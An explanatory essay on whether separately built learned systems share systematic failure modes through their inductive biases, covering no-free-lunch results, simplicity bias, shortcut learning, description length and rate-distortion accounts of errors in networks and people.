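# Do learned systems share systematic failure modes because of their inductive biases?

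## What would it mean for learned systems to share failure modes?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting examples rather than from rules that someone wrote by hand. Spam filters, image classifiers and chatbots are learned systems. Most recent ones are neural networks, which turn an input into an answer through a long series of simple calculations. Training sets the adjustable numbers, called weights, that these calculations depend on. A failure mode is a kind of mistake that recurs under recognisable conditions, such as an image classifier missing cars whenever they are off the road.

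If separately built systems share failure modes, a second system is a poor check on the first, and a fault that one developer finds is probably in other developers' products too.

### Training, testing and distribution shift

Training starts from examples that pair an input with the right answer, its label. CIFAR-10, a standard collection, contains 60,000 tiny photographs labelled with ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. A learning algorithm takes part of the collection and returns a rule that assigns a class to any image of that size. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish the share of training examples that such a rule misclassifies from the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same source. Nobody can calculate that probability exactly, because nobody has a full description of the source. Engineers estimate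 it by counting errors on labelled examples held back from training. A rule generalises if it does well on inputs that played no part in training.

The estimate is reliable only while the inputs in use resemble the inputs in the collection. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier trained mostly on photographs of cars on highways. The classifier can score well by detecting the highway. Held-out photographs from the same collection also mostly show highways, so the test does not expose the problem, and the classifier starts making errors when it is given a photograph of a car in a field. Much smaller shifts also reduce accuracy. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes how Recht and colleagues tested image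 classifiers on new test data for CIFAR and for ImageNet, a larger collection. Accuracy dropped, but the best models kept nearly the same ranking, and Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to minor differences between the old and new images.

### A red circle

Suppose the training data contain only red squares, all with the label A, and blue circles, all with the label B. The test then includes a red circle. With two colours and two shapes there are four possible objects, and training covers two of them. Exactly four rules fit the training data perfectly:

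| Rule | Red circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|
| Red objects are A, blue ones B | A | B |
| Squares are A, circles B | B | A |
| Everything is A except blue circles | A | A |
| Everything is B except red squares | B | B |

The training data fit every row equally well. A learner that uses colour calls the red circle A, and one that uses shape calls it B. If the true labels follow colour, the shape learner gets both new objects wrong. Any other shape learner gives the same wrong answers, even if another company wrote it in another programming language. A learner that uses the third row gets only the blue square wrong, so it shares half of the shape learners' errors. All of these learners had perfect training scores, and they would also have had perfect scores on held-out examples if those were more red squares and blue circles.

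### Inductive bias and its sources

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it end up with one of these rules when several fit equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote this standard definition in their survey. Saying that a learner "prefers" colour is shorthand for saying that its training tends to produce a rule based on colour.

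Mitchell also argued that a learner with no bias cannot generalise at all, and the table shows why. An unbiased learner would have to keep every rule that fits the examples and go with the majority prediction. On the red circle, two rules predict A and two predict B, and the blue square also produces a tie. More examples settle only the labels of the objects they contain. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general version by counting the rules that fit the data and showing that, at every unseen input, they divide equally among all the possible answers. In the paper's example, the task is to guess a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, given that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it sends 0 to 0, but a cubic formula, in arithmetic that wraps round at 19, fits the same three points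 and sends 0 to 9. In all, about 288 quintillion functions fit those points.

A neural network's bias has several sources, including its architecture, the layout of its calculations. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the textbook example of a convolutional network, an image classifier that applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. This builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Wilson calls such a constraint a restriction bias, because it excludes some rules entirely, and contrasts it with a soft bias, which allows every rule but favours some. Smaller components also affect the bias. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) treats the activation function, the simple curve that each unit applies to its input, as something designers can tune to change the bias.

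Architecture alone leaves open much of what a network will learn. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, yet networks of the same design generalise well when the labels are real. They could therefore have represented a huge number of rules that fit the real data but generalise poorly, and training did not produce those rules.

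The training algorithm may be part of the explanation. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, surveys proofs about gradient descent, the usual method, which changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the error. In the simplest case, fitting a weighted sum of the inputs, an idealised version of gradient descent ends at the perfect solution closest to its starting point, while other algorithms end at different ones. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, used each of three algorithms to train a small network on three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence. The network trained with the algorithm called Shampoo retained more of the earlier tasks, and its internal states occupied fewer dimensions, even when all three runs began from the same weights.

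Researchers disagree about how much the training algorithm matters. Goldblum and colleagues attribute good generalisation mostly to the architecture, citing networks that generalise well without gradient-based training. But their argument concerns average accuracy, and two systems with the same average can fail on different inputs, so equal scores are weak evidence of shared failures. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes such a case in financial time-series forecasting, where different algorithms reached statistically indistinguishable test errors but selected different functions.

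The objective, the penalty that training reduces, is another source. Vardi reports that the proofs about which solution gradient descent selects hold for penalties that shrink exponentially as an answer becomes more confidently right, and that penalties that shrink more slowly lead to a different preference. The last source is the encoding of the input. A learner that receives greyscale pictures cannot learn the colour rule, whatever its design. Encoding also affects which rules count as simple, because a rule that is short in one notation can be long in another, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress.

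One therefore cannot infer a system's bias from its architecture alone. Wilson cites a finding that vision transformers, which lack the built-in constraint of convolutional networks, can after training treat shifted objects more consistently than convolutional networks do. Different architectures may have much the same bias, and changing the training algorithm may change the bias of a system even if its architecture stays the same.

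### The no-free-lunch theorem

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proved a result that people usually take to mean that no bias is best. If we count only errors on inputs outside the training set and score each answer as right or wrong, then for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely, as many possible problems on which the first does better as problems on which the second does. This holds even if one algorithm picks the method with the best held-out score and the other picks the method with the worst. In the table above, if each of the four rows is equally likely to be the truth, every learner will, on average, get one of the two new objects right.

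The theorem depends on giving every possible labelling of the world the same weight, and almost all of those labellings have no pattern. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because under equal weights past examples carry no information about new ones. Wolpert said he was not claiming that algorithms perform equally well in practice. He also noted in a working paper that the symmetry between algorithms does not hold for some other ways of scoring, such as squared error. Without equal weights, a weaker statement still holds, that every learner that works from data alone does badly on some problem on which another learner does well.

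Even in its strongest form, the theorem doesn't determine how often learners make the same errors. With two possible labels, two learners that give the same answer for a new object are either both right or both wrong, and if their answers differ, only one is wrong. Averaged over all labellings, each learner is wrong half the time, but how often two learners fail together depends entirely on how often their answers agree.

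Goldblum and colleagues respond to the theorem by arguing that real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible problems. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. For random labels, that program is about as long as the labels themselves. Using trained networks, they compressed the labels in real datasets far below the size that random labels would need. They then tested whether networks have a matching preference for low complexity. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on web pages, into images with no meaningful layout, and convolutional networks still predicted the labels well. They also generated sequences from untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 with random weights, and short repeating patterns appeared far more often than they would by chance.

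The untrained copies are the most telling part of this evidence, because their preference for simple patterns cannot come from training data. If many designs start out with this preference, that would help explain why they succeed on so many problems. It would also give them a common way to fail on any task where the true rule is more complicated than some other rule that fits the training examples.

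Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that the match between simple data and simple rules explains as much as it seems to. "The world is simple" is a very strong assumption, and they suggest that some of the simplicity may come from people, who choose, sort and clean the data before training. If they are right, a bias that suits curated datasets could suit the wider world less well. The bias's past record does not settle the question either. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to learning a bias from earlier problems, so that learning also needs a bias to start with.

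### Two senses of compression

Researchers often describe learning as compression, which can mean two things. In one sense, the learner finds a short rule that reproduces the labels. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) uses this sense and measures a rule by its description length, the bits needed to write down the rule and correct its mistakes, so the labels can be recovered exactly. In the other sense, the network reduces the input to a smaller internal representation and discards the rest. Engineers analyse this in terms of rate, the number of bits kept, and distortion, how large the resulting errors are on average. Both kinds of compression can lead to the same mistake. Suppose colour was enough to predict the label in training, but shape now decides it. A learner whose rule uses only colour may still represent shape, and a little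 retraining could then correct the rule. If its representation has discarded shape, no new rule applied to that representation can recover it.

### Four claims, and what counts as sharing

To say that learned systems share failure modes because of their inductive biases is to make four claims:

1. Learned systems err systematically, so that their mistakes follow a pattern.
2. Someone who knows the system and its training can predict the pattern in advance.
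3. Different learners make the same errors.
4. They do so because they have the same inductive bias.

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next. The colour learner and the shape learner both err systematically and predictably, but they share no errors. Two systems may also make the same errors for reasons unrelated to inductive bias.

"The same errors" can also mean several things. Two car classifiers might share a type of failure, relying on the background, but fail on different photographs because one relies on roads and the other on driveways. They might fail on the same photograph of a car in a field but give different answers, one "tractor" and the other "horse". The closest match is for both to answer "tractor". If three systems vote and fail on different photographs, the majority is usually right. If they fail on the same photograph with different answers,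 their disagreement is at least a warning, but if they all give the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like confirmation. Evidence that systems share one of these kinds of error does not establish that they share another. For example, many networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to force a wrong answer, but this does not show whether the same altered input fools them all.

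Shared training data and difficult items can also make systems fail in the same way, even if they don't share a bias. If an annotator had mistakenly labelled a batch of red circles B, the colour learner and the shape learner might both reproduce the mistake, since both are trained to fit the labels they receive. Almost any system, and most people, will fail on a photograph too dark to show either colour or shape.

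Experiments can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If learners with different designs behave differently after training on the same data, the design matters. If one design makes the same errors after training on unrelated datasets, the data are unlikely to be the cause. Testing whether difficulty is the cause requires a comparison with many other systems, or with people. But an error can have more than one cause. The shape learners' error on the red circle would disappear if they had a different bias, or if someone added a few correctly labelled red circles to the training set. The causes are even harder to separate in commercial systems, because their developers use much of the same text and many of the same design ideas, so comparing finished products doesn't isolate the effect of either.

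## Why do neural networks prefer simple rules, and which errors does that predict?

Simplicity bias is a learner's tendency to settle on simple rules when more complex ones fit the training data equally well. In neural networks, some of this bias exists before training begins. Researchers can measure it by repeatedly setting a network's weights at random and recording which rules result.

### Random weights mostly produce simple rules

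In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) sampled random weights for a network that takes seven yes-or-no values and returns a single yes or no. The seven values have 128 possible combinations, and a rule gives an answer for each, so there are 2^128 possible rules, or about 3 × 10^38. The network can express almost all of them. If random weights produced every rule equally often, even the study's largest sample, ten billion networks, would almost certainly contain no repeated rules.

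Some rules turned up repeatedly. When the rules were ranked from most to least common, their frequencies followed a smooth curve. Extending that curve to all possible rules implies that the most common rule is about 10^39 times as likely as the rarest. That figure is an extrapolation, because no feasible sample would contain the rarest rules. All the common rules were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity by writing out each rule's 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and testing how well the string compresses with the Lempel–Ziv method, which exploits repeated patterns and so hardly shortens a string that has none. The string for a rule that always answers yes, for example, compresses to almost nothing.

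They explain the result with a bound from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of program length. It applies to many procedures that turn random settings into outputs, and for a network it reads

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the rule f, K(f) is the approximate complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the rule. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the ceiling on the probability by the same factor. If networks have a bias, the bound gives its form, but only the experiment shows that they have one. More intuitively, *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that a complex rule needs precisely adjusted weights, which random draws rarely produce.

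Engineers train networks rather than choosing their weights at random, so findings about random weights matter only if training leads to the same rules. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison across many datasets and architectures. In it, gradient descent arrived at a given rule about as often as random sampling of weights did when only the networks that fit the training data were kept.

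### How strong the bias has to be

A mild preference for simple rules would have little effect, because complex rules far outnumber simple ones. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of rules, so about 2^K rules have complexity K. Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of a random standard network producing any single rule roughly halves with each extra bit, falling as 2^(−K). The two effects cancel, so a random network is roughly as likely to produce a rule of one complexity as of another. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), rules with 100 extra bits of complexity would together be about a thousand times as likely as the simpler ones.

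They varied the strength of the bias to find out what it contributes. They used networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, because drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the bias in these networks. Each network trained on 64 of the 128 combinations and was tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 rules fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked among them with equal probability did no better than chance on the test half. Networks with an ordinary range of starting weights did far better on simple targets. Widening the range eightfold made them much less accurate, although the simplest rules were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average rule.

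The strongly biased networks most often settled on a rule simpler than the true one, while the weakly biased networks most often settled on a more complex one. As the true rule became more complex, the advantage of the strong bias shrank, and on very complex rules every network did badly. Mingard and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Weakening the bias reduced accuracy, but by less when they corrupted a quarter or half of the training labels, which makes the target more complex.

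So a network biased toward simple rules should fail where the true rule is complex. But two such networks will reliably make the same errors only if both learn the same oversimplified rule.

### The bias depends on common components

Teney and colleagues tested which parts of a network produce the bias. The most important was the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU networks with random weights produced simple functions at every depth and weight scale tested. With tanh or sine activations, the functions became more complex as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. Networks also tended towards simpler functions when they had residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, or layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard average and spread. Changing the activation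 function in untrained copies of GPT-2 changed how repetitive their output was.

They also built a network with no preference for simple functions. With random weights it produced something like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new inputs.

Because the bias depends on a network's components, researchers can predict a failure and then remove it. Teney and colleagues gave networks lists of whole numbers and trained them to say whether the sum, divided by 10, leaves a remainder in the lower half of the possible range. ReLU networks learned this. When the divisor was 7 or 4, the correct answer flipped more often as the sum grew, and ReLU networks fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after the researchers tuned the scale of the numbers inside them. *Do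 We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* describes a practical case of the same problem, in which networks trained to store a single picture have trouble with sharp edges. The usual remedy is to replace the activation function with sines, Gaussians or wavelets.

Even if the bias is optional, the way researchers choose designs could explain why it is so common. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular because researchers were collectively searching for designs that work on real data, where simple patterns are common. Developers who have never seen each other's code could therefore build networks with much the same bias. However, most of these experiments used very small networks, and even networks with similar average complexity produced visibly different patterns.

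### A simple cue beside a complex one

In the experiments described so far, the network had to find one correct rule. Real inputs often contain several cues that each predict the label, and the bias then affects which of them the network uses. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses datasets built to isolate this choice. It defines a cue as simpler if a boundary based on it needs fewer straight pieces. In one dataset, each example consists of 50 numbers, any one of which is enough to classify it correctly. The first number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut-off separates the classes. Each of the other 49 falls into one of five bands that alternate between the classes, so a rule based on it needs four cut-offs.

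After training, they shuffled one kind of cue among the test examples so that it no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the simple number reduced the networks' score from 1 (perfect) to about 0.5 (chance), but shuffling all 49 complex numbers left it at 1. The networks were using only the simple cue. This held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and recurrent networks, which process an input as a sequence. In a related test with fully connected networks, it held for all twelve combinations of three training algorithms and four activation functions.

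They repeated the test with images. The top half of each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed a car or a truck that matched it. Four well-known image classifiers, including ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, used only the digit. The classifiers could have used the vehicle, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Networks relied on the simple cue even when it was less accurate than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple cue so that a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time, and left the complex cues perfectly predictive. They tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six networks. The best version of each network still relied on the noisy cue and had a test accuracy of about 95%. When the noisy cue was removed, the same networks learned the complex cues from the same number of examples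 and made almost no errors.

Shah and colleagues also tested ensembles, groups of networks whose answers are averaged. They trained several networks of one design from different random starting weights. When the data contained a single simplest cue, and that cue was noisy, every network relied on it and misclassified the same examples. Averaging ten networks gave 75% accuracy, the same as one network alone. When all the cues were equally simple, the networks came to depend on different cues, and averaging ten of them improved accuracy by about 20%. The design was the same in both cases, so the shared errors arose because the data contained one cue simpler than all the others.

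Teney and colleagues ran a similar test, in which a band of colour and the handwritten digit beside it both predicted the training label. Their results seem to conflict with the finding that the activation function made no difference, but their networks with tanh, Gaussian and sine activations also relied on colour when the networks' internal values were small. These networks learned the digit best when the values were of intermediate size, and less well when they were larger. Replacing the activation function is therefore not enough if the values stay small.

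Experiments on artificial datasets don't show how often real data offer such a stark choice. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for one class of simple networks and tested such networks on existing image datasets. The networks' answers again depended on a small part of the information in the input, although the rest was enough to classify most images.

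### The cost of a rule

A shortcut is a rule that relies on a cue that works on the training data and similar test data but fails when conditions change. Whether a network learns a shortcut should depend on how much simpler the shortcut is than the alternatives and how much less accurate it is. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) combines these two factors into a single quantity, the description length.

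Suppose someone has the inputs of a training set, and you want to send them the labels in as few bits as possible. You can first send a rule, at a cost of L bits, and then send whatever the rule fails to predict. If labels are partly random, even the best possible rule leaves some cost per label, H. A less accurate rule adds an excess cost per label, D. For N examples the total is

L + N × (H + D)

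Every candidate rule has the same H, so H does not affect which is cheapest. The best rule is the one with the smallest L + N × D. The cost of the rule itself is fixed, but the cost of its inaccuracy grows with the number of examples. A short, inaccurate rule is therefore cheapest on a small dataset, and a longer, more accurate one eventually overtakes it. Two rules cost the same when

L₁ + N × D₁ = L₂ + N × D₂, which gives N = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

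Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.2 excess bits to encode each label, while a sound rule takes 1,100 bits to describe and needs 0.05 excess bits per label. The sound rule is 1,000 bits longer but saves 0.15 bits per label, so the shortcut gives the shorter total description until there are about 6,667 examples (1,000 / 0.15). If the shortcut were less accurate and needed 0.4 excess bits per label, the sound rule would give the shorter total after about 2,857 examples.

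There can also be an upper limit on the number of examples for which the sound rule gives the shortest total description. The sound rule still leaves 0.05 bits per label unexplained, and a more complicated rule might explain them by using details of how the data was collected. For example, it might use signs of which camera took a picture, together with the backgrounds typical of cars for that camera. Such a rule is more accurate on the training data and on similar test data, but it can fail on pictures from a new camera. Suppose it takes 6,100 bits to describe, which is 5,000 more than the sound rule, and leaves none of those label bits unexplained. Its total description length, counting both the rule and the unexplained bits, falls below the sound rule's once there are more than 5,000 / 0.05, or 100,000, examples.

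| Training examples | Shortcut (bits) | Sound rule (bits) | Camera rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,150 | 6,100 |
| 10,000 | 2,100 | 1,600 | 6,100 |
| 200,000 | 40,100 | 11,100 | 6,100 |

A learner that minimises description length would use the sound rule only when it has between about 6,667 and 100,000 examples. More data from the same cameras would first fix one failure and later cause another. Adding cameras should help more, because it makes cues that differ between cameras less accurate.

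### Do networks switch where the theory predicts?

Marty and colleagues tested this by having networks sort pictures of handwritten digits into those below 5 and the rest. The pictures came from two artificial environments. In one, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the other the colours were reversed.

In the first version of the task, three quarters of the pictures came from the same environment, so colour was a shortcut that gave the right label 75% of the time, while the digit always gave it. In the second version, the environments were equally common, which made colour useless on its own, and the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit was right 85% of the time. Every picture also had a watermark in its last column of pixels, taken from a set of 50 patterns for one environment or a different 50 for the other. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could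 identify the environment and combine it with the colour to predict every label exactly.

To predict the switches, they needed the length of each rule in bits. They made datasets in which only one cue was informative, trained networks on larger and larger samples, and added up how much worse each network predicted new labels than the fully trained one did. By this measure, a rule is short if the network can learn it from few examples. They then trained networks on the original data and recorded how many examples it took for the networks to switch their main cue.

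Across tasks with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermark patterns, the predicted and observed numbers correlated at 0.976 and were also close in absolute terms. Networks stopped relying on colour sooner when it was noisier, and started using the watermarks later when there were more of them to memorise. In the second version, networks relied most on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes, as the theory predicts. However, the networks switched gradually, using both cues at once near the crossover. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it compares rules that each use separate cues.

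This is good evidence that the speed at which a network learns each cue alone predicts which cue it will use when several are available. However, all the networks were small and fully connected, with two hidden layers, because measuring learning speed means training a network from scratch many times. The theory also does not explain why networks learn colour quickly, because the researchers measured learning speed by training the same kind of network that they then tested.

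The noisy cue in Shah and colleagues' experiment is harder for the theory to explain. The cue gave no information about the label for one example in ten, so describing the labels with it takes an extra 0.1 bits per label on average, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. A learner that minimised description length would have switched to a complex cue unless the complex rule took at least 4,000 more bits to describe than the simple one. Shah and colleagues did not measure description length, so their result does not refute the theory. But the networks fitted between 98% and nearly 100% of the training labels, more than the noisy cue can explain, so they must have memorised many exceptions, which also take bits to describe. Gradient descent may sometimes keep a cue that an ideal compressor would have dropped.

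### Different learners, different costs

The lengths in the worked example depend on the learner as well as the data, because in this theory the learner is the language that sets the length of each rule. Marty and colleagues note in a footnote that prior knowledge built into the learning algorithm changes a rule's length.

A standard theorem limits how much the length of a rule's shortest description can differ between two general-purpose programming languages. For any rule, the difference is at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The shortcut and the sound rule are only 1,000 bits apart, and a translator can easily be longer than that, so the theorem does not rule out that the shortcut is the longer rule in another language.

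Two learners can rank rules in the same order of simplicity but differ in how many bits they need to describe each rule. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, an earlier round of training on broad data, shortens the description of complex rules because the network has already learned part of them. Suppose pretraining shortens the description of the sound rule from 1,100 bits to 400 and changes nothing else. The crossover falls from 6,667 examples to 2,000. On a dataset of 4,000 examples, a network without pretraining would then take the shortcut and a pretrained one would not. They would make different errors even though both minimise description length and the shortcut is simpler for both. Conversely, pretraining two different designs on the same broad data could bring their description lengths closer together. If both then took the same shortcut, the cause would be partly shared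 data as well as shared bias.

Real learners seem to agree partly about what is simple. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2023) compared a range of image classifiers, from a support vector machine, an older method that is not a neural network, to classifiers built on large pretrained networks. It ranked pairs of image classes by how accurately each classifier told them apart. Any two classifiers' rankings agreed to some extent. Agreement was high between a small fully connected network and a small convolutional one, and much lower between the support vector machine and a classifier built on a network pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures. The distance between the average pictures of two classes, a measure based on the images alone, barely predicted how difficult the pair was for a standard network. The rankings are indirect evidence, because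 two classifiers can find the same pair of classes difficult and still use different cues to separate them.

Bell and Sagun also found an error that simplicity bias predicts even without a misleading cue. They trained a network on an easy task, telling flowers from aquatic mammals, and a hard one, telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores, with equal numbers of examples. The network eventually fitted all the training examples, but on new images the gap in accuracy between the two tasks was larger than when separate networks learned them. The size of this effect varied with the architecture, the number of weights and the length of training. Joint training also widened the gap for photographs of people and of household objects, where the harder groups corresponded to race or household income. Balancing the number of examples therefore does not guarantee equal accuracy.

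If the same rules are simple for a small network and a large one, the small network can help predict the large one's errors. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so a very limited network that does well on a hard problem is probably using a superficial cue. The paper proposes using such networks to detect shortcuts in a dataset before training a larger model. The method will miss shortcuts that are simple only for the larger model.

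## Which errors follow from keeping only part of the information?

Besides using a short rule, a learned system can save bits by dropping details of its inputs. It must then give the same answer to inputs that differ only in those details, so it makes mistakes when they need different answers. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the lowest average error, with worse mistakes counting more, that any system can achieve with a given number of bits. In simple cases, it also shows which mistakes the best system makes.

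### Four animals and one bit

Suppose a camera outside a village reports the animals that pass. Dogs and cats each make up 45% of them, and wolves and lynxes 5% each. The camera recognises every animal but can send only a 0 or a 1 for each, which the villagers translate into a name. Two signals allow only two names for the four kinds of animal, so some reports will be wrong.

If every mistake costs the same, the best names are "dog" and "cat", which are right 90% of the time. All the errors then fall on wolves and lynxes. The camera could report wolves as dogs or as cats, because both are equally wrong. Wolves become dogs and lynxes become cats only if confusing similar animals costs less than confusing dissimilar ones. Other costs lead to other errors:

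| Cost of a mistake | Cheapest one-bit code | Animals misnamed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for any mistake | Dogs and cats correct, wolves and lynxes called either | Wolves and lynxes (10%) |
| 1 within a family (dog–wolf, cat–lynx), 3 between families | Wolves called dogs, lynxes called cats | Wolves and lynxes (10%) |
| As in the row above, but 20 for missing a wolf | Dogs called wolves, lynxes called cats | Dogs and lynxes (50%) |
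| 0.1 between two pets or two wild animals, 3 between a pet and a wild animal | One name for both pets, one for both wild animals | One kind of pet and one kind of wild animal (50%) |

When the penalty for missing a wolf is 20, missing all of them adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the average penalty per animal, while calling every dog a wolf adds only 0.45. Dogs are nine times as common as wolves, so the code switches to calling dogs wolves once the penalty for a missed wolf is more than nine times that for a false alarm. Most of the errors are then made on dogs, a common animal.

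In the last row, one village could call every pet a dog and another could call every pet a cat. Both codes are optimal for the same animals and costs, but among the pets, the first village misnames only the cats and the second only the dogs. So two systems can compress equally well and still fail on different inputs.

In the general theory, x is the true input and x̂ is what the system reports. L(x, x̂) is the loss from reporting x̂ when the truth is x, and the distortion D is the average loss. The rate R is the mutual information between x and x̂, the number of bits by which the report reduces uncertainty about the input. The rate-distortion curve gives the lowest possible rate for each level of distortion.

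Getting the lowest possible error rate from a given number of bits can require encoding many inputs together. If all mistakes count equally, the camera could cut its error rate from 10% to about 7% by sending reports in long batches, still using one bit per animal on average. It would then misname about 44% of the wolves and lynxes and under 3% of the dogs and cats.

In *The geometry of efficient codes*, D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo (2025) found similar errors in trained networks with limited capacity. They trained the networks to compress small pictures into a code and reconstruct them. Each picture showed two vertical bars, one above the other, and each bar could be in any of 13 positions. Specifying both positions takes about 7.4 bits. With a capacity of about 14 bits, the network's code varied smoothly with each position. With less than half a bit, it grouped the pictures around four prototypes,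 in which each bar was either on the left or on the right.

In a related experiment, D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, used pictures of between 1 and 50 squares. They fitted a simple formula that estimated the number of squares from each network's code. The estimates became less accurate as capacity fell, and those from low-capacity networks were systematically too low when there were many squares. People also tend to underestimate large numbers of objects seen only briefly. Underestimation of large numbers is predictable if the code carries little information about the number, because the best estimate then stays close to the average.

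### How confusion depends on cost

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for how people and animals generalise from one stimulus to another. He placed stimuli in a "psychological space", where distance represents how different they seem, and found that the tendency to treat two stimuli as the same falls exponentially with the distance between them. *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (Sims, 2018) derives the law from rate-distortion theory.

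The derivation starts from the form that an optimal system's confusions must take:

p(x̂ | x) ∝ p(x̂) × e^(sL(x, x̂))

The left side is the probability of reporting x̂ when the truth is x. It depends on how often the system reports x̂ overall, p(x̂), and on how serious the mistake is. The number s is the slope of the rate-distortion curve at the point where the system operates. It is negative, so more serious mistakes are rarer.

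Shepard measured generalisation between two stimuli by multiplying the probabilities of confusing them in each direction, dividing by the probabilities of identifying each correctly, and taking the square root. In that ratio the overall frequencies cancel. If a mistake costs the same in both directions and correct answers cost nothing, what remains is

G = e^(sL(x, x̂))

If a mistake with a penalty of 1 has a generalisation strength of 0.5, mistakes with penalties of 2 and 3 have strengths of 0.25 and 0.125. Shepard's law follows if the penalty for confusing two stimuli is their psychological distance.

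The cancelled frequencies still affect individual errors. The camera's batch code reports about 21% of wolves as dogs but only about 0.15% of dogs as wolves, although the two mistakes carry the same penalty. An optimal compressor therefore tends to report rare things as common ones much more often than the reverse.

Sims fitted the theory to nine experiments in which people identified tastes, colours, musical timbres and other stimuli, and their confusions closely followed the predicted curve. But he had estimated the penalty for each kind of error from those same confusions. Almost any pattern of confusions is optimal under some set of penalties, so a close fit alone is weak evidence for the theory.

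Sims's other tests are more convincing. In an old experiment on recognising consonants through noise, the theory predicted how the slope of the curve would change with the noise level, with no further fitting. In another, people judged the loudness of tones for points. The inferred loss function was lopsided in the same way as the penalties when overestimates lost more points than underestimates, and symmetrical when the penalties were equal. Sims also tested the JPEG image format, whose loss function can be read from its algorithm, and its distortions followed the exponential law too.

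The exponential curve has a competing explanation. *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception* (Frank, 2018) derives it from general requirements on any scale of measurement, so finding the curve in a new system doesn't establish that the system compresses efficiently. The payoff experiment is better evidence, because changing the payoffs changed the errors.

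### The same law, different failures

If people and networks both follow the law, we might expect them to fail alike. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, compared how people and 18 image networks sorted pictures into 16 categories. The pictures were degraded in 12 ways, including blur, noise and reduced contrast. For each system, they counted how often it mistook each category for every other, inferred the penalties that would make those confusions optimal, and calculated a rate-distortion curve.

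The theory closely reproduced the confusions of both people and networks, but their trade-off curves had different shapes. Caglar and colleagues measured curvature, the variation in a curve's slope, and interpret high curvature as a sign that a system holds up until a threshold and then fails abruptly. Most families of network had between 1.3 and 2.2 times the human curvature, and networks that can use only small patches of an image had about 29 times as much. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, was about as accurate as people, but its curve was steeper and had higher curvature. Vision transformers did not differ reliably from people in curvature.

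The "abruptness" describes the inferred curve, so accuracy may not fall the same way in practice. In tests, networks with higher curvature did lose accuracy more abruptly as noise-like damage increased, but they lost it more gradually under changes such as reduced contrast. The inferred costs were also only weakly related to the networks' internal states, with a median correlation of about 0.08.

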